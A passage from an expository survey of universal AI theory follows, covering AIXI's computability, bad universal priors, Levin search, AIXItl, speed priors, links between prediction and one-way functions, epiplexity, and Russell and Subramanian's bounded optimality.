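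| Epsilon-optimal policy for a known computable environment | Δ₁ | Yes, and computable |
| Discounted AIXI, original value function | at most Δ₄ | No, for some universal machines |
| The same, epsilon-optimal | at most Δ₃ | No, for some universal machines |
| Discounted AIXI, recursive value function | at most Δ₃ | Not proved either way |
| The same, epsilon-optimal | Δ₂ | Yes |

A program can produce rising estimates of the universal prior by simulation, as with the halting probability described earlier. Prediction requires dividing one such estimate by another. Both rise, so their ratio may go up or down as it converges.

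Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives a short proof by Sterkenburg that these conditional probabilities are not lower semicomputable. If they were, a program could approximate them from below. It could write zeros until its estimates showed that another zero had a probability of at least one half, then write a 1, and repeat this forever. The resulting sequence would be computable, so the probability assigned to each next bit would have to approach one. This contradicts the fact that each 1 would have a probability of at most one half.

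AIXI is not computable, whichever universal machine defines the prior. Leike and Hutter proved this with an environment that gives no reward as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 forever after it deviates. If AIXI were computable, this environment would be too, so it would have some positive weight w in the prior. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own behaviour, so its expected reward in this environment would fall towards zero and eventually below w. Deviating would then be worth at least w, so AIXI would deviate from its own behaviour, which is a contradiction.

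### Ties and environments that end

The lever example has a tie when three pulls are left, because both levers are worth exactly 1.5. A program that only has converging estimates may find the left lever slightly ahead, then the right, then the left again, and never settle. A fixed rule such as "pull left if they are equal" requires the program to detect exact equality, which takes one more quantifier than estimating the values and so moves the policy up one level in the hierarchy.

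An epsilon-optimal agent can instead keep its current choice until another action's estimate is ahead by a fixed margin. Once the estimates are accurate enough, each switch is a real improvement, so the agent can switch only finitely many times. The margins must be small enough that the losses over all later steps total less than epsilon. Leike and Hutter note that epsilon may also shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate, so the agent loses little.

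The other obstacle comes from programs that stop producing output. Some programs print x and then nothing more, so M(x0) + M(x1) is less than M(x). Similarly, some of AIXI's hypotheses describe environments that may end. Hutter's original definition, which Leike and Hutter call iterative, weights the total reward of each history of length m by its probability, and then lets m go to infinity. If the environment ends early, the history never reaches length m, and the rewards already received are not counted.

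Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives a reward of 0.01 and the environment continues forever without further rewards. Under the original definition, the agent chooses 0.01 over 1, because that definition counts only futures in which the environment never ends. The recursive definition multiplies each reward by the probability of receiving it, whatever happens afterwards, so the agent chooses 1.

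The recursive definition is also easier to approximate. Rewards are never negative, so looking further ahead can only raise the total, and a program can approximate that total from below. Under the original definition, the total may collapse at any later time if the environment ends. Leike and Hutter used this possibility to build a universal machine for which even epsilon-optimal AIXI must solve Π₂-hard problems. After certain observations, one action gives a reward of 1/2 per step forever, while the other gives 1 per step as the environment works through a list of searches, and the environment ends if any search fails. Choosing correctly requires knowing whether every search succeeds. The two actions differ in value by at least 1/8, so for small epsilon, an epsilon-optimal agent must still choose correctly.

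Removing both obstacles makes AIXI limit-computable but not computable. For some universal machines, an epsilon-optimal agent with the recursive value function must still solve the halting problem, because one action gives reward 1 forever if a given program halts and no reward otherwise. The exact recursive version is undecided in the table because Leike and Hutter proved Π₂-hardness for the best policy in certain other environments, but only Σ₁-hardness for AIXI.

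### Whether a limit is enough

Leike and Hutter want a limit-computable ideal so that an ordinary program can approach it, but a limit with no known rate of convergence gives little guidance. For the universal machines just mentioned, no program can compute a sufficient running time for the approximation, because that would make the policy computable, which it is not. Limit-computability also puts no condition on the answer at any particular stage of the calculation, so a program whose first trillion answers were all "do nothing" could still qualify.

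Leike acknowledges in his thesis that criteria requiring good behaviour only in the long run have a similar weakness, since an agent can satisfy them and still be lazy for any finite time. He would prefer finite-time guarantees, but considers them impossible in such a general setting without further assumptions.

Limit-computability therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent design is useful, but checking for it can help expose a bad definition. The value function that Leike and Hutter rejected on computability grounds also makes the agent give up reward, as the choice between 1 and 0.01 shows. Researchers have tried to get closer to an agent that can run by setting explicit time limits, as in AIXItl, and by using priors that penalize slow programs.

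### The choice of universal machine

The universal prior depends on which universal machine defines it, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. This choice changes the bound on prediction errors for a computable sequence by at most a constant. If a 200-bit interpreter lets machine A run machine B's programs, switching from B to A raises the bound by at most 200.

A constant can still be large compared with a short sequence. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, concede that for any short string and any continuation, some universal machine predicts that continuation. They reply that the effect fades as data accumulate, and that putting existing scientific knowledge before the sequence means it is never short.

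No such guarantee exists for AIXI, because its prior affects which data it collects. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs universal machines that make AIXI behave badly. One of them produces the "indifference prior" for an agent with a fixed lifetime and two actions. This machine uses the first bits of each program to decide, separately for each step, whether to swap the two actions. All combinations of these bits are equally likely, so neither action is ever better than the other.

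The dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow almost any computable policy π. It gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. While the agent follows π, this environment and the ordinary mixture make the same predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights. If the ordinary mixture has about 1% of the weight, the expected reward for deviating is less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent therefore keeps following π as long as it expects π to earn more than 0.01.

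An agent with this prior may do very badly. In a task that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, π might predict only every third bit correctly. AIXI would then do worse than random guessing, even though Solomonoff induction on the same machine would soon predict a computable sequence without errors. (If AIXI cared only about the next reward, it would predict well, because later punishments would not matter to it.)

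Requiring the machine to be natural would take a satisfactory definition of "natural", which nobody has. Limiting the length of interpreters still leaves a choice of which machine serves as the standard. The limit may also exclude little, since with the 1% figure, a machine with the dogmatic prior needs only seven extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. Leike and Hutter also report that Markus Müller tried to average over all universal machines, weighting each by how easily the others simulate it, and found that no stable set of weights exists.

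Rathmanner and Hutter's remedy might help AIXI if the knowledge supplied in advance included the results of actions the agent would otherwise avoid. A record of π alone would not help, however much data it contained.

These results weaken the main claims that AIXI is optimal:

- A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. AIXI has this property, but so does every other policy. For any policy, there is a computable environment that rewards it forever for its choice at some history and gives a competitor nothing.
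- AIXI has the highest possible Legg–Hutter intelligence, a score that Shane Legg and Hutter defined as an agent's expected reward averaged over all environments with the weights w(ν). But it has the highest score only if the same machine defines both the agent and the score. With different machines, AIXI may come close to the lowest score, and a policy of doing nothing may come close to the highest.
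- Researchers also conjectured that AIXI would come to act optimally in every computable environment, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts. Laurent Orseau proved that it does not, because AIXI may stop exploring too soon.

More exploration solves part of this problem. In Thompson sampling, the agent occasionally picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike's thesis reports that the expected gap between this agent's value and the optimum goes to zero in every environment the agent considers possible.

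But an agent that explores everything will also walk into traps. Suppose one of two buttons leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to a reward of 0 forever. The agent has no evidence about which is which, so either choice may trap it. Once it is in the trap, all actions are equally bad, so it counts as acting optimally from then on.

Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of machine. AIXI still learns to predict the consequences of its own policy correctly and is still the best agent according to its own prior. It also learns to act optimally if its hypotheses include only Markov decision processes in which no mistake is permanent and it looks further and further ahead as time passes.

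### AIXI as an upper bound on machine intelligence

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses AIXI as the top of a scale of intelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is lower on the scale and is roughly as capable as a median person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is between AGI and AIXI and outperforms large groups of human experts at almost everything. The scale is modeled on the Legg–Hutter score, which AIXI maximizes by definition.

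The bound applies only to an average. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment. In the two-button example, it gets no reward in one of the two environments, where an agent that happened to press the other button would get the full reward.

Computable agents can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. If each step counts for 99% as much as the one before, an agent can come within 0.01 of that score by using a table of AIXI's actions for every possible history of the first 459 steps. But nobody could fill in the table without already being able to compute or closely approximate AIXI. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force approximations would need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains in intelligence.

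The intelligence scale has also been described as a continuum, but whether it is one depends on the universal machine. Leike and Hutter give an example in which a single environment has 99.9% of the weight, and the agent's first action there determines whether it receives a reward of 1 forever or 0 forever. Every agent that does not randomize then scores either below 0.001 or above 0.999.

The theory gives a firmer bound on how efficiently any system can learn from data. In pure prediction, no system can make many fewer errors than Solomonoff induction in the long run, whichever universal machine is used, up to a constant. Genewein and colleagues mention data efficiency among the limits the theory makes precise.

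The bound on the intelligence of agents is much less informative. For any computable policy, one can choose a universal machine under which the policy scores as close to AIXI as one likes. If human behaviour is computable, this is true of people as well, so the score alone cannot establish that agents could be much more intelligent than humans. Genewein and colleagues expect that they could be for reasons that do not depend on AIXI, including the speed, memory and perfect copying of digital systems. They say they do not use the score literally, and they list the choice of machine among the theory's shortcomings, along with AIXI's inability to model other agents like itself. They also acknowledge that an average over all computable worlds may not be the right measure of usefulness in the actual one.

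## Universal agents with a limit on time

To keep the generality of AIXI in an agent that a computer could run, researchers have mostly considered every program, as AIXI does, but limited how long each can run. Leonid Levin used this idea in 1973, before AIXI was proposed, for a search algorithm that is as fast as any other, up to a constant factor.

### Levin's universal search

Levin search applies to problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the prime factors of a number. It runs all programs in parallel, checks every output and stops at the first correct answer. A program of l bits gets a fraction 2^(−l) of the time. No program is the beginning of another, so these fractions add up to at most one. If a program of l bits takes time T to find and check a correct answer, Levin search takes at most 2^l · T.

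Suppose a 20-bit program can factor a certain number in one second. Levin search gives it one step in every 2²⁰ (1,048,576), so the search finds the factors within about 12 days. A 10-bit program that needs an hour of running time gets 1,024 times as many steps but would take about 43 days, so the 20-bit program finishes first.

A computer with one processor can do the search in phases, as *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes. In phase i, each program of l bits runs for up to 2^(i−l) steps. A 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps therefore finishes in phase 30, where its limit is 1,024. Each phase takes at most 2^i steps in total, so the first 30 phases take at most about two billion. Restarting every program in each phase only about doubles the work.

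The factor 2^l depends on the program, not on the number being factored. Levin recalls noticing that this gives an optimal algorithm, up to a constant factor, for every search problem of this kind. If P = NP, for example, Levin search already finds satisfying assignments for satisfiable formulas in polynomial time, although nobody could say which polynomial.

Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, asked whether the slowdown could be polynomial in the program's length instead of exponential. This would imply P = NP. If a formula with n variables has a satisfying assignment, some program of about n bits prints it in about n steps, and a search with a polynomial slowdown would find that program in polynomial time.

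Making useful programs shorter can still reduce the factor for particular tasks. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver applies Levin search to a series of tasks and lets new programs reuse solutions to earlier tasks.

### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Levin search is no help when answers are hard to check, and its constant factor never goes away. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, replaced that factor with 5 and dropped the need for a quick check. The algorithm starts from a program that solves the problem, perhaps very slowly, and looks for faster programs that provably give the same outputs. It divides its time among three processes:

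1. The first gets 10% of the time. It goes through all proofs in a formal system and lists every program that it finds to be equivalent to the original, together with a proved bound on its running time.
2. The second also gets 10%. It computes these bounds for the current input and keeps track of the program with the lowest one.
3. The third gets 80%. It runs the program that currently has the lowest bound for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, until a run finishes.

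Let p be any program with such proofs, and let t(x) be its time bound on input x. Hutter's algorithm then takes at most

5 · t(x) + d · (time to compute t(x)) + c,

where d and c depend on p but not on x. The factor of 5 comes from the third process. It may have to wait for the first power of two above t(x), which is at most 2t(x), and all its runs up to that point add up to at most 4t(x) steps. Since it gets 80% of the time, the total is 4t(x)/0.8.

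Hutter's example is multiplying two n × n matrices. The school method takes about 2n³ steps, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found one that takes on the order of n^2.81. If a provably correct method that takes about n² log n steps exists, Hutter's algorithm takes at most five times as long on large matrices, even if nobody ever discovers that method.

The additive constant c makes the algorithm useless in practice. The bound on c is at least 40 · 2^(k+1), where k is the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, the bound is more than 10³⁰² steps. Hutter admits that the constants are tremendous and suggests reading the result as a warning about notation that hides them.

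### AIXItl

Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* defines AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI. AIXItl considers all agent programs of at most l bits and allows each t steps of computation before every action. Each program outputs a proposed action and an estimate of its future reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate.

Without a further condition, a useless program could be selected by always giving an enormous estimate. AIXItl therefore admits a program only if there is a proof, of limited length, that its estimates never exceed its true expected reward under AIXI's mixture of hypotheses. Before its first action, AIXItl generates every string of the permitted length and checks which ones are such proofs. It then runs every admitted program at each step and counts a program's estimate as zero if the program doesn't finish in time.

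With l = 100, about twelve characters of text, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ candidate programs. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second would need about 40,000 years to run them all for a single step, and AIXItl allows each of them t steps before every action. Each further bit doubles the work. There are fewer programs to run if few have short enough proofs, but searching through the proofs usually takes even longer because a proof about a program tends to be much longer than the program.

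Hutter proved that AIXItl's estimate is always at least as high as that of any program that meets the three limits on length, time and proof. AIXItl can still earn less reward than one of these programs, because it follows whichever has the highest estimate. Suppose one program would earn 0.9 but has a provable estimate of only 0.1, while another would earn 0.2 and has an estimate of 0.2. AIXItl follows the second. Hutter concedes this but doubts that, beyond a certain complexity, a program could find good actions without any process that justifies them. Switching between programs may also do harm. For example, one chess program may be unable to continue another's plan mid-game.

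Joel Veness and colleagues gave up universality to build MC-AIXI-CTW, an agent that runs on an ordinary computer. They introduced it in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009; journal version 2011). Its hypotheses are trees that specify which recent bits of the history affect the next one. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) explains how the agent gives larger trees less prior weight and averages over all the trees with context-tree weighting. There are 458,330 trees of depth 5 or less, yet each new bit changes only six nodes in the calculation. To choose actions, the agent samples possible futures instead of computing the full expectimax formula.

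The test games included tic-tac-toe, a biased version of rock-paper-scissors, a three-card form of poker, small mazes, the tiger problem and a Pac-Man game in which the agent saw only part of the board. MC-AIXI-CTW came close to optimal play in the small games but did not master Pac-Man. It also cannot learn rules that depend on arbitrarily old observations, such as the cooperative strategy that no Moore machine can follow.

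### Measures that charge for time

Kolmogorov complexity counts only the length of the shortest program for a string, but several other measures also take running time into account. Suppose that the best programs for a certain 1,000-bit string are these:

| Program | Length in bits | Steps | Length + log₂(steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 20 | 2³⁰ | 50 |
| Fast | 35 | 2¹² | 47 |
| Stored copy | 1,010 | 2¹⁰ | 1,020 |

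The string's Kolmogorov complexity is 20. Its time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, written Kᵗ, is the length of the shortest program that prints it within t steps. This is 35 if t is 2²⁰ and 1,010 if t is 2¹⁰. Levin's measure, confusingly written Kt, has no fixed time limit. It is the lowest value of length plus log₂(steps) among all programs that print the string, which is 47 here. If the string is easy to recognize, Levin search finds it in about 2⁴⁷ steps. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, both measures are computable in principle, because only finitely many programs and steps need to be checked.

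Charles Bennett's logical depth measures time instead of length. The depth of a string is the shortest running time among programs that print it and are at most s bits longer than the shortest such program. In the example, the depth is 2³⁰ if s is 5 but only 2¹² if s is 15. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) gives chess endgame tables as an example of deep objects. The rules of chess are short, but computing the result of every endgame position from them takes a lot of computation. A random string is shallow because its shortest program just prints a stored copy.

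### Speed priors

A speed prior is a version of the universal prior that gives slow programs less weight. Schmidhuber proposed the first one, S_Fast, in 2002. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) added another, S_Kt. If program p prints the data in t steps, it contributes 2^(−|p|)/t to S_Kt and about 2^(−2|p|)/t to S_Fast.

For the string in the table, the universal prior gives the slow program 32,768 times as much weight as the fast one, while S_Kt gives the fast program eight times as much weight. S_Fast gives the slow program 4,096 times as much weight because it penalizes length twice as heavily as S_Kt does. But as a sequence gets longer, programs whose running time grows faster than the fastest program's lose all influence under both speed priors.

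The argument that bounds the number of errors Solomonoff induction makes also works for S_Kt. Suppose a 20-bit program prints the first n bits of a sequence in n² steps. Each error at least halves the prior probability of the data, and this probability never falls below 2^(−20)/n². A predictor that uses S_Kt therefore makes at most 20 + 2 log₂ n errors, or 59 in the first million bits and 79 in the first billion. Solomonoff induction would make at most 20, however long the sequence.

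Filan and colleagues proved a similar bound for random sequences whose probabilities a polynomial-time program can compute to within a constant factor. If a predictor that knows the true probabilities makes E errors on average, S_Kt makes at most 2D + 2√(ED) more, where D grows no faster than log n. They proved a logarithmic bound for S_Fast only for deterministic sequences, and they suspect that the result for random sequences does not extend to S_Fast.

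The methods that Filan and colleagues found for computing these priors take exponential time for S_Fast and doubly exponential time for S_Kt. No polynomial-time method exists for either. If one did, a fast program could generate a sequence on which the predictor is always wrong, as with any computable predictor, which would contradict the bound's logarithmic limit on errors. However, if a polynomial-time program generates the sequence, approximating S_Fast on it takes only polynomial time.

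Vladimir Vovk constructed a polynomial-time predictor in 1989, but its user must choose a time limit for the hypotheses in advance. Each hypothesis must also be a program of at most about log n bits for n bits of data, so there are few enough hypotheses for the predictor to try them all.

### Prediction and one-way functions

Trying all programs takes time exponential in their length. Whether a predictor can avoid this depends on an unsolved problem in cryptography, the existence of one-way functions. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. Given the function's output on a random input, every polynomial-time algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces that output. Multiplying two large random primes is a common candidate.

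If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom generators. These are fast programs that turn a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish from coin flips. No such algorithm can therefore predict the next bit noticeably better than chance. Solomonoff induction would soon predict the bits well, because it tries every seed. Similarly, Hutter argues in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that AIXI needs little data to learn to decrypt messages, because a short program can decrypt them by factoring the public key. That program is extremely slow, however.

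Russell Impagliazzo and Levin proved a converse in 1990. Suppose a fast program turns a random seed into a string, and a predictor is given the first half of the string. The function from seeds to first halves is easy to compute, so if one-way functions do not exist, a fast algorithm can work backwards to a random seed among those that produce this half. Running the program on that seed gives a second half with nearly the right probabilities.

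*Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) states that one-way functions do not exist if and only if every polynomial-time sampler can be inverted in the following sense. For every polynomial p, there is a polynomial-time algorithm that recovers seeds from the sampler's outputs, and the joint distribution of recovered seeds and outputs is within 1/p(n) of the true one for infinitely many input lengths n. The algorithm may depend on the sampler and may use some extra stored information for each input length. It only has to succeed on typical outputs, so the theorem concerns average-case prediction.

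In 2023, Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima showed that if one-way functions do not exist, a learner can also succeed without knowing the source. Its running time is exponential in the data's computational depth, which is roughly the number of bits that a time limit adds to the shortest description. This depth is usually small for the outputs of a fixed sampler, so the learner is fast on average. But for a source with an s-bit program, the depth can be about s bits, which makes the running time exponential in s again.

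Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, describe a stronger goal that rules out this overhead. The source may be any randomized program of at most s bits that prints m blocks of n bits within t steps. The learner sees the earlier blocks and must generate the next one from a distribution within ε of the true one. It may fail at a fraction δ of positions, on average over the source's outputs. It must do this for every such source, in time polynomial in all these quantities, including s.

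Hirahara and Nanashima proved in 2026 that this goal is achievable if a fast randomized algorithm can distinguish strings that have a short, fast program from strings that have no short program, even a slow one. Their learner treats most of the earlier data as given information that its hypotheses can use, and calculates probabilities only for a short recent stretch. In a long sequence, most stretches add little computational depth, so the exponential overhead applies to only a few of them.

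The fast learner needs more data than Solomonoff induction. With one-bit blocks, s = 100 and ε = δ = 0.1, Solomonoff induction needs about 10⁵ blocks, ignoring constants, while the proved bound for the fast learner is about 10¹³. Goldberg and colleagues list closing this gap as an open problem.

Achieving the stronger goal would imply that one-way functions do not exist. It is unclear whether the converse is true, so the "if and only if" is known only for average-case prediction.

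Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) that one-way functions exist if and only if the time-bounded complexity Kᵗ, for a polynomial time limit, is mildly hard to compute on average. Mildly hard means that every fast algorithm gets the value wrong for a noticeable share of random strings. Universal extrapolation is therefore infeasible exactly when Kᵗ is hard to compute in this sense.

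The existence of one-way functions was still open when Goldberg and colleagues wrote in October 2026. A proof that they exist would also prove that P ≠ NP. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that month does not settle the question, because a subexponential algorithm can still be far slower than a polynomial one.

If one-way functions exist, as most cryptographers assume, no fast agent can predict every fast environment. This is compatible with the success of machine learning. Goldberg and colleagues point out that practical methods are not known to work for all the sources these theorems cover.

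### Information for bounded observers

A pseudorandom string has a short description, but an observer with limited computing time can learn nothing useful from it. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) define two quantities that account for this limit. They consider all programs that can both generate samples and compute the probability of any given data within a time limit T. They choose the one that minimizes the sum of its own length and the average number of bits needed to encode the data using its probabilities. Epiplexity is the length of this program, and time-bounded entropy is that average number of bits.

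Suppose a 100-bit program leaves 10,000 bits to encode, while a slower 600-bit program leaves 9,000. The second has the lower total, 9,600 bits compared with 10,100, so if T is long enough to run both, the epiplexity is 600 and the entropy is 9,000. If T is too short for the second program, the same data have an epiplexity of 100 and an entropy of 10,000.

If a secure pseudorandom generator stretches a 128-bit seed to a million bits, the output has at most 128 bits of Shannon entropy. Finzi and colleagues proved that, for polynomial-time observers, the output's time-bounded entropy is close to the maximum of a million bits and its epiplexity is close to a small constant.

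They also trained language models on cellular automata, in which a rule repeatedly updates each cell in a row based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. The models had to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 updates. They soon learned to do this under rule 15, so entropy and epiplexity were both low. They made no progress under rule 30, which gave high entropy and almost no epiplexity. Under rule 54 they kept improving as training continued, which gave high epiplexity and moderate entropy. The three rules are about equally short, so the difference comes from what the models could learn in the time available.

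These measurements are estimates, because nobody can search all programs for the best one. Finzi and colleagues searched only among neural networks. Their simpler method measures how far the training loss stays above its final value, added up over the whole run. Its estimates are typically several times higher than those from their more rigorous method, though the two usually rank datasets similarly. They proved only that, if one-way functions exist, epiplexity can grow as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. The growth they see in some natural data is much faster.

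Sunehag applies a similar idea to what a system can do, defining its grasp of a task as the set of performance levels it can reach with at most w units of work and at most λ bits of additional input. The definition has to fix λ because a hint can reduce the work needed. Suppose the task is to find the one 30-bit string that a given program accepts, and the system tests the candidates in order. It may need 2³⁰ tests, or about a billion, but a hint that supplies the first 10 bits reduces the maximum to about a million.

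Built-in knowledge can also reduce the computation a system needs. Under rule 102, a cell's next state is 1 if exactly one of the cell and its right-hand neighbour is 1. Simulating 1,024 steps to find one cell's state takes 524,800 updates. But when the number of steps is a power of two, the result depends only on the starting states of the cell itself and the cell that number of places to its right. A system that knows this shortcut can scan 1,025 cells and compare the first with the last. It has a better grasp of the task than a system that can only simulate. Sunehag counts the work of discovering the shortcut separately and calls it acquisition depth.

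Some systems cannot be ranked this way. For example, one chess engine may play better than another with a second per move but worse with an hour. Grasp also differs from the asymptotic optimality of Levin search, which no algorithm can beat by more than a constant factor on problems with checkable answers. If the fastest program for a task has 100 bits and needs one second, Levin search is only guaranteed to finish within 2¹⁰⁰ seconds, so its grasp of the task may be very poor at any time limit that is practical on a real computer.

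## Choosing the best program when computation has a cost

Universal methods such as Levin search are optimal only up to constants too large for any real computer to handle. One can instead start with a particular computer and ask which of the programs it can run would do best. Decision theory is usually about which action is best, and theorists took several decades to separate that question from the question of which program is best.

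### Thinking about how long to think

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces the subject to 1955, when the economist Herbert Simon called for a theory of choice that fits the information and computing power organisms actually have. Simon's agents satisfice, meaning they set an aspiration level for each thing they care about and accept an option that meets every level. A house seller, for example, might take the first offer above $300,000 instead of calculating the value of waiting for a better one. According to *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026), Simon later shifted attention from whether an outcome is optimal to whether the process that produces it is feasible.

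Satisficing describes many real decisions, but it does not determine how high the aspiration level should be. Russell and Subramanian note that researchers have calculated the best level for certain problems, but without varying the rest of the agent's design.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed a more general standard in 1971. A type I rational agent maximizes expected utility, and a type II rational agent also accounts for the cost of deliberation. Suppose an agent is offered a bet on a remote digit of π. Ordinary expected utility theory assumes that the agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, so the agent would have to compute the digit. A type II rational agent does not compute the digit if doing so costs more than the bet could pay.

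Deciding whether a calculation is worth doing itself takes computation, and so does deciding whether to make that decision carefully. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) reports Reinhard Selten's 2001 argument that this regress makes it logically impossible to optimize on unfamiliar problems when decision time is scarce. An agent facing an unfamiliar problem must first find a method for solving it, and before that, a method for finding methods.

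Russell and Subramanian trace the difficulty to the focus on a single decision. At each move, a type II rational chess program would run exactly those calculations that lead to the best move within the time limit. But it would also have to select these calculations, and selecting them may take longer than carrying them out. A quick rule of thumb will sometimes select badly, and following it in those cases can be justified only by its results over all the positions the program will meet. A designer can weigh these results in advance, so the agent only has to run the program.

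### Four notions of rationality

Russell and Subramanian compare four standards, which differ in what has to be optimal:

| Standard | What has to be optimal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Each action, at the moment the agent must take it | Finding the best action takes time |
| Calculative rationality | The action the program eventually returns, given the situation when it started | The answer may come far too late |
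| Metalevel rationality (type II) | The computations that lead to each action | Choosing computations also takes computation |
| Bounded optimality | The program | The best program may be hard to find |

Most early AI research aimed at calculative rationality. A calculatively rational chess program chooses the right move, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

Bounded optimality has a short formal definition. Let L_M be the set of programs that a machine M can run, and let **E** be a class of environments with a probability for each. V(l, M, **E**) is the expected utility of the histories that program l produces on M in these environments. A program is bounded-optimal if it equals

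l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all l in L_M.

A perfectly rational agent maximizes the same quantity over all agent functions, whether or not M can produce them. The formula for bounded optimality has no separate penalty for computing time because the environment keeps running while the program computes, so V already includes any loss from acting late.

### Sorting mail against the clock

Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that sorts letters. A camera photographs the address, and a neural network reads the postcode and recommends a bin. The next letter arrives at a random time, and a signal announces it. The machine must then act on its best recommendation for the current letter or send that letter to a reject bin.

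The machine can choose from several networks, each with a running time and a quality, meaning the expected reward for following its recommendation. If the machine knows the deadline, it should run only the highest-quality network that finishes in time. If there is no deadline and each second instead reduces the reward by a fixed amount c, it should run only the network with the highest quality minus c times its running time. With a random deadline, running several networks in turn may be better than running only one.

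Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere in the next 10 seconds. A fast network takes 2 seconds and has a quality of 0.2, a medium one takes 5 seconds and has a quality of 0.5, and a slow one takes 7 seconds and has a quality of 0.7. If the machine runs the fast network and then the medium one, it has the fast answer from second 2 to second 7 and the medium answer afterwards. The expected reward is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The medium network alone has the same expected reward, and no sequence has a higher one. If the fast network took only 1 second, the expected reward of the sequence would be 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is higher than that of any single network.

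At least one optimal sequence runs the networks in order of increasing quality. With 40 networks, this still leaves 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) sequences, but dynamic programming finds the best one without trying them all.

In a simulation, Russell and Subramanian used 40 networks and assumed that a network running for t seconds reads a postcode correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), which is 59% after one second and 93% after three. The performance of both the best sequence and the best single network peaked at about six letters per minute, where the sequence did about 7% better on the same hardware. When arrival times varied more, the sequence did just as well but the single network did worse, because a quick first answer is useful when the next letter comes early.

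This machine is provably bounded-optimal, but only among programs that run the given networks one after another. A program that used the first network's output to choose the second might do better.

### Optimal up to a faster machine

Exact optimality is as awkward a goal here as it is in ordinary complexity theory, where researchers usually ignore constant factors. Russell and Subramanian therefore defined asymptotic bounded optimality. Let V*(l, M, n, **E**) be the lowest value that program l achieves on machine M in any environment of complexity n. Program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every n > n₀,

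V*(l, kM, n, **E**) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, **E**),

where kM is a version of M that runs k times as fast. In other words, the program needs only a faster computer to match any rival in the worst case. The definition speeds up the machine instead of giving the program more time, because these programs decide for themselves how long to run. For problems in which only a correct answer counts and faster is better, the definition reduces to the usual notion of an algorithm that is optimal up to a constant factor.

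The best program also depends on how urgent the decision is, which the designer may not know. Russell and Subramanian construct a universal program that works without a known deadline. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then those for 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, keeping the best answer so far. Suppose another program returns an answer after t seconds. The first time budget of at least t seconds is less than 2t, and all the budgets up to and including that one add up to less than 4t. So on a machine four times as fast, the universal program has an answer at least as good by time t. If the programs for the separate deadlines are only asymptotically optimal, their constant factors multiply the factor of four.

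With the three original networks, the universal program runs the fast network for the 2-second and 4-second budgets and the slow one for the 8-second budget. On a machine four times as fast, the fast network's answer is ready after half a second and the slow network's after 2.75 seconds. The program's expected reward is about 0.55, compared with 0.25 for the best sequence on the original machine. A sequence designed for the faster machine and this deadline would have an expected reward of 0.58, so not knowing the deadline lowers the expected reward by only about 0.03 in this case.

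The universal program still needs a way to determine when to stop. If there is a deadline, a signal at that time is enough. If the value of an answer falls steadily with time and there is no signal, the designer must specify how good an answer has to be for the program to stop. This threshold is one of Simon's aspiration levels.

### Which computations are worth doing

An agent can also control its own deliberation while it runs, which is called metareasoning. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the agent's choice minus the cost of computing. Suppose action A is worth 0.6 and action B is equally likely to be worth 0.3 or 0.7. The agent would pick A if it computed nothing more. If it first computed B's value, it would switch to B half the time and gain 0.1 when it did. The expected gain is 0.05, so the computation is worth doing if its cost is lower than that. If B could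 be worth only 0.3 or 0.5, the same computation would have no benefit, because it could not change the choice.

Metareasoning often relies on anytime algorithms. A performance profile describes how the quality of such an algorithm's answer grows with time, and the agent can use it to decide when to stop. The decision is simple if each second brings less improvement than the one before. Otherwise, two computations may be worth doing together even though neither is worth doing alone, and an agent that considers them one at a time will stop too early.

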